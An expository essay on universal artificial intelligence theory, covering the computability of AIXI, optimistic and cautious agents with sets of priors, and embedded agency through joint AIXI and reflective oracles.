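*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that, for every universal machine, no program can choose AIXI's actions, even without calculating any probabilities. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. Some computable environment would then give a reward of 0 as long as the agent followed this policy, and a reward of 1 forever after its first departure. Suppose this environment has weight 0.001. AIXI would receive only zeros in it. Its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, so at some point it would expect less than 0.001 from continuing. But departing would be worth at least 0.001, because the environment has predicted every percept correctly and so its weight can't have fallen. AIXI would therefore depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

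Leike and Hutter then measure how far AIXI is from computable. A quantity is *limit computable* if some program prints guesses that converge to the right answer, though nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. They argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise ordinary programs can't approximate it and it can't guide practical research. Harder problems require a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any program will halt. The table gives their upper bounds for an agent with an infinite horizon and discounting.

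| Agent | Best policy | Policy within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the environment, which is computable and never ends | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI, counting every reward it receives | limit computable with a halting oracle | limit computable |
| AIXI, counting only histories that never end | limit computable with a stronger oracle | limit computable with a halting oracle |

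Exactly optimal policies are harder to compute because of ties. If two actions are equally good, the agent may choose either, but it is hard to establish that they are equally good. An agent that tolerates a small loss $\varepsilon$ doesn't need to establish this. Leike and Hutter point out that $\varepsilon$ can shrink over time at any computable rate, so the agent loses little.

The last row describes Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon, under which the agent counts only endless histories. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action 2 gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further rewards. The agent chooses action 2, even though it gives less reward. Leike and Hutter also construct a universal machine for which even the approximate policy under this definition is not limit computable. Counting every reward therefore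 gives an agent that is more sensible and easier to compute. Their results leave open whether that agent's exact policy is limit computable.

The probability that Solomonoff's prior loses to programs that stop raises a similar issue. Leike shows that rescaling the prior at every step keeps it limit computable. Removing all programs that stop instead gives a result that is not limit computable for some universal machines, although this solution looks cleaner.

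Exploration adds no further difficulty at this level. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes a limit-computable agent that, unlike AIXI, is weakly asymptotically optimal.

One can therefore defend the axioms as a standard that programs approach as they get more computing time. But a limit-computable agent answers a bet with a guess it may later withdraw, and its guesses at any moment may be inconsistent with each other. The theorem doesn't determine which inconsistencies matter least when the agent has to stop computing.

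### Axioms for an optimist

Planning has practical limits too. In their 2015 paper, Sunehag and Hutter discuss an approximation of AIXI that Joel Veness and colleagues built in 2011. It uses a restricted class of environments, which lets it update its weights efficiently, but it simulates the future only to the end of the current episode. With a discount factor of 0.99999, rewards about 100,000 steps ahead still matter, and no program can simulate that far at every step in a complex domain. Like the agent that plays Pac-Man one game at a time, an agent that plans over too short a period will explore too little. Sunehag and Hutter therefore loosened the axioms so that an agent may take chances that a strict maximiser of expected reward would refuse. The new axioms mostly concern the bets it rejects:

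1. The agent either accepts or rejects every bet, never both.
2. If it rejects a bet, it does not reject the other side of that bet.
3. If it rejects two bets, it rejects their sum and any positive multiples of them.
4. It rejects every bet that is certain to lose.

The important change is to symmetry, since the agent may now accept both sides of a bet. The rejected bets still form a convex cone, but the cone can be narrower than a half-space, so it determines a *set* of priors instead of a single one. The agent accepts any bet with a positive expected value under at least one of these priors. With two outcomes, two priors are always enough, the ones that give the first outcome its lowest and highest probabilities. With three outcomes, the cone can be round, and describing it then takes infinitely many priors.

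Suppose an optimistic agent thinks the probability of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6. A bet that wins 0.9 on heads and loses 1.1 on tails is worth $0.54 - 0.44 = 0.10$ at the higher probability, so the agent accepts it. By the same calculation at the lower probability, it also accepts a bet that loses 1.1 on heads and wins 0.9 on tails. Together the two bets lose 0.2 however the coin lands.

Sunehag and Hutter reply that an agent making a series of decisions doesn't accept several bets at a time. They add that if the agent sees an outcome only when it accepts a bet, it has to bet to learn, and what it learns early can increase its later earnings.

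A bookmaker could get around the first part of this reply by offering the bets one after the other, but the optimist would then lose only if it ignored the first bet when judging the second. Holding the first bet is worth 0.10 under its more favourable prior, and adding the second would turn this into a certain loss of 0.2, so it should refuse. More generally, an optimist that compares total positions trades only if the trade raises the highest expected value of its position under any of its priors. That value starts at zero and can't become negative through such trades, so the agent never reaches a sure loss. This still holds if the agent learns something between trades, provided it conditions every prior on what it sees, because a position with a non-negative expected value under some prior still has one after at least one of the possible observations.

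When it chooses a policy, the optimist follows the rule

$$\pi^\circ \in \arg\max_\pi \max_{\xi \in \Xi} V_\xi^\pi,$$

where $\Xi$ is its set of priors, and it repeats the calculation at every step. In the earlier example with two levers, a Bayesian agent that gave environment A a weight of 0.05 pulled the safe lever forever. Now add a second prior that gives A a weight of 0.5. Under this prior, trying lever 2 once is worth $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.45 = 0.725$, compared with 0.5 for the safe lever. The optimist tries lever 2, learns which environment it is in, and acts optimally from then on.

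An optimist doesn't explore for its own sake. Sunehag and Hutter compare an option that returns between 0 and 0.3 with one that returns between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that only wants to reduce its uncertainty may try the first option, but an optimist never does, because the first option's best case is worse than the second's worst case. The optimist would prefer a third option that returns between 0.2 and 0.85 to the second, although the third's average return is lower if every value in each range is equally likely.

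### When optimism leads to the best policy

Sunehag and Hutter's Theorem 19 shows why optimism helps an agent learn. It concerns an agent with a single prior $\xi$, which therefore still satisfies the strict axioms. The theorem has two conditions:

- *Domination*: for some constant $c > 0$, the prior gives every event at least $c$ times its probability in the true environment $\mu$. Any mixture that gives $\mu$ a positive weight does so.
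- *Optimism*: from some time on, the agent's estimate of the best attainable value is at least as high as the true one, so $V_\xi^*(h_t) \ge V_\mu^*(h_t)$ for the history $h_t$.

With probability 1, the value of the agent's policy in the true environment then comes within any $\varepsilon > 0$ of the best value and stays there. The proof relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Because of domination, the agent's predictions about the results of its own policy $\pi^*$ eventually agree with the truth, and so does its estimate of that policy's value. Hence, for all large enough $t$,

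$$V_\mu^{\pi^*}(h_t) \ge V_\xi^{\pi^*}(h_t) - \varepsilon = V_\xi^*(h_t) - \varepsilon \ge V_\mu^*(h_t) - \varepsilon.$$

The equality holds because the agent follows the policy that is best under $\xi$, and the last step uses optimism. The Bayesian agent stuck on the safe lever in environment A satisfies domination but not optimism, because it thinks the best attainable value is 0.5 when it is actually 1.

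A designer can make a prior optimistic by adding an environment with a high reward. In Sunehag and Hutter's example, six states form a line. The agent starts at the left end, where the reward is 0. The four states in the middle each give $-1$ per step, and the state at the right end gives either $+1$ or $-1$ per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the right end and staying there has a value of about 3.1 in the good case. Walking there and back has a value of about $-6.1$ in the bad case, so an agent that considers the two cases equally likely stays at the left end. If the designer adds a third environment with a reward of 100 at the right end and gives it a weight of 0.05, the agent walks to the right end. If it finds $+1$ or $-1$ there, the agent can rule out the third environment and then acts optimally. But the designer has chosen the prior for its effect on behaviour, so we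 can no longer read the weights as her opinion about which environment is likely.

For a finite set of priors, Sunehag and Hutter prove a similar theorem with a weaker condition. Every prior must dominate the true environment, but only one needs to be optimistic at each moment. They suggest that a designer who can't decide on a universal machine could pick several that seem natural and use all the resulting priors. Using several priors helps, but it can't guarantee success in every computable environment. An optimistic agent that breaks ties by a fixed rule follows a deterministic policy, and Lattimore and Hutter had already proved that no deterministic policy becomes optimal in every computable environment. So for any finite set of universal priors, there must be some computable environment in which none of them stays optimistic enough.

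An optimistic agent can't choose between actions if its infinite class of hypotheses includes every computable environment. For any history and any next action, some computable environment fits the history and gives maximum reward forever after that action. Every action therefore has the highest possible value. This is why Sunehag and Hutter's optimists work with a finite set of hypotheses and add new ones over time.

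In a finite class of deterministic environments that includes the true one, the guarantee is much stronger. The optimist follows the best policy for its most promising hypothesis until an observation refutes it. For a class of $N$ environments, the number of steps at which its value falls short of the best value by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$(N-1)\,\frac{-\ln\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\big)}{1-\gamma}.$$

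The bound is about 414 steps with ten environments, a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where total discounted reward can be as high as 10. Like asymptotic optimality, the bound doesn't rule out an early, irreversible mistake. Sunehag and Hutter consider an agent that first excludes every action that would be disastrous in some environment, then chooses optimistically among the rest. In the heaven and hell example, this agent would exclude both actions.

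### Sets of priors and the worst case

According to Sunehag and Hutter, Gilboa and Schmeidler studied axioms for models with sets of priors in 1989, and Walley developed a related theory of imprecise probability. Agents in these models are usually cautious and judge a bet by its *lowest* expected value across the priors. Sunehag and Hutter obtain the cautious version by exchanging the roles of accepting and rejecting in their axioms. The table compares three agents that bet on a coin. One gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5, and the other two consider 0.4 and 0.6 possible.

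| Payoffs (heads, tails) | Value at 0.4 | Value at 0.6 | Optimist | Single prior | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, −1.1) | −0.30 | 0.10 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| (1.1, −0.9) | −0.10 | 0.30 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| (1.5, −0.9) | 0.06 | 0.54 | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The cautious agent makes the opposite mistake to the optimist's. It refuses both (1.1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1.1) when it judges each bet separately, although together they win 0.2 for certain. Caution is reasonable if the agent only makes predictions and would learn the outcome anyway. If it has to act to learn, caution can prevent it from learning. For example, a cautious agent that thinks lever 2 might always give nothing will never try it.

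*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed, uses the worst case for a different purpose. A hypothesis can be a whole set of environments, and the agent evaluates a policy by its worst result in the set. For example, a hypothesis can specify that every second bit copies the one before it and leave the other bits open. A Bayesian agent has to assign probabilities to the other bits, even if it knows nothing about them. The theory is meant for worlds that are too complicated for the agent's class to include in full, as long as the agent can describe some part of them correctly. But a hypothesis that leaves a lot open also guarantees little, because the worst case may be very bad. Wyeth and Hutter's use of the Choquet integral for missing probability follows the same cautious principle.

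### An agent inside its own world

AIXI is separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think of themselves as simulated by the game. A real machine is *embedded*, meaning that its processor is part of the same world as its sensors.

The betting axioms are harder to apply to an embedded agent, because accepting a bet can change the probability of the outcome. For example, an agent that accepts a ticket paying 1 if it pulls lever 2 at the next step has a reason to pull lever 2. The theorem for bets assumed that the probability of an outcome doesn't depend on whether the agent accepts the bet.

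The true environment may also lie outside the agent's class. For example, the program that prints the sequence $z$ contains a copy of the agent and always prints what the copy considers less likely. A computable agent that faces such a program has given its actual environment zero weight. AIXI has a similar problem with other AIXI agents, because its actions are generally not computable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI may not belong to the first one's class.

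If the true environment is not in an agent's class, the agent loses the guarantees that depend on giving the truth positive weight. Suppose all the candidates treat each observation as a separate coin toss. Consider a policy that takes a bad action as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and acts well after the first exception. This policy is nearly optimal in every candidate, because a long alternation is very unlikely. But if the real observations alternate forever, the policy takes the bad action at every step. An exact maximiser of expected reward wouldn't choose that policy, but it can also go wrong. If messages keep promising it a large reward for further bad actions, and its prior gives such messages a very low probability unless they are true, it may believe one false promise after another.

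In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter study *joint AIXI*, the most direct way to put AIXI into its world. It applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the same programs must predict both. The agent therefore treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses assign the agent's next action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. After the action, joint AIXI gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Ordinary AIXI would leave the weights unchanged, because its hypotheses don't predict the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter also show that if one program generates the actions and another, chosen independently, generates the percepts, the joint approach recovers AIXI's usual mixture up to a constant factor. Treating AIXI as separate from its world thus amounts to assuming that its policy and its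 environment are independent.

Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that joint AIXI fails. Wyeth and Hutter test this assumption in an environment where each percept repeats the agent's last action. The actions replace the bits that an adversary chose in their earlier example with copied bits. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to all the copies so far tends to zero, whereas under AIXI's mixture it stays above a positive constant for every sequence. So an agent that treats its actions as part of the data can fail to learn even a very simple environment.

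This is a worst-case result about beliefs and doesn't show that joint AIXI would behave badly. The harmful sequences of actions are not computable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. They consider the worst case because choosing the best action is a harder computation than any in the agent's hypotheses. The agent's actions don't come from the distribution it believes in, so the usual learning theorems don't apply to them. As before, rescaling the prior restores learning for deterministic environments, whatever the agent does.

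Another remedy is to let programs consult a *reflective oracle*. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, enlarged AIXI's class to include such programs. The oracle answers questions about the probable output of programs that may themselves consult it, and it avoids contradictions by answering at random where necessary. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it will print 1 with a probability above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle gives each answer with equal probability, the program prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and neither answer is wrong. The trick that produced $z$ therefore no longer takes the environment out of the class. An agent with such an oracle can belong to its own class and give positive weight to worlds that contain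 agents like itself.

Some reflective oracles are limit computable. Leike used this to construct a limit-computable class in which agents can learn to predict one another. Agents that share any unknown computable environment and use Thompson sampling over this class converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than a small amount by changing only its own policy.

Wyeth and Hutter call the reflective version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. They say its main limitation is its unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how such an agent would treat changes to its own program. A related agent, Self-AIXI, plans only one step ahead and is uncertain about both its environment and its own policy. Its theory requires the agent's class of policies to contain an optimal one, which Wyeth and Hutter say is easy to ensure with reflective oracles.
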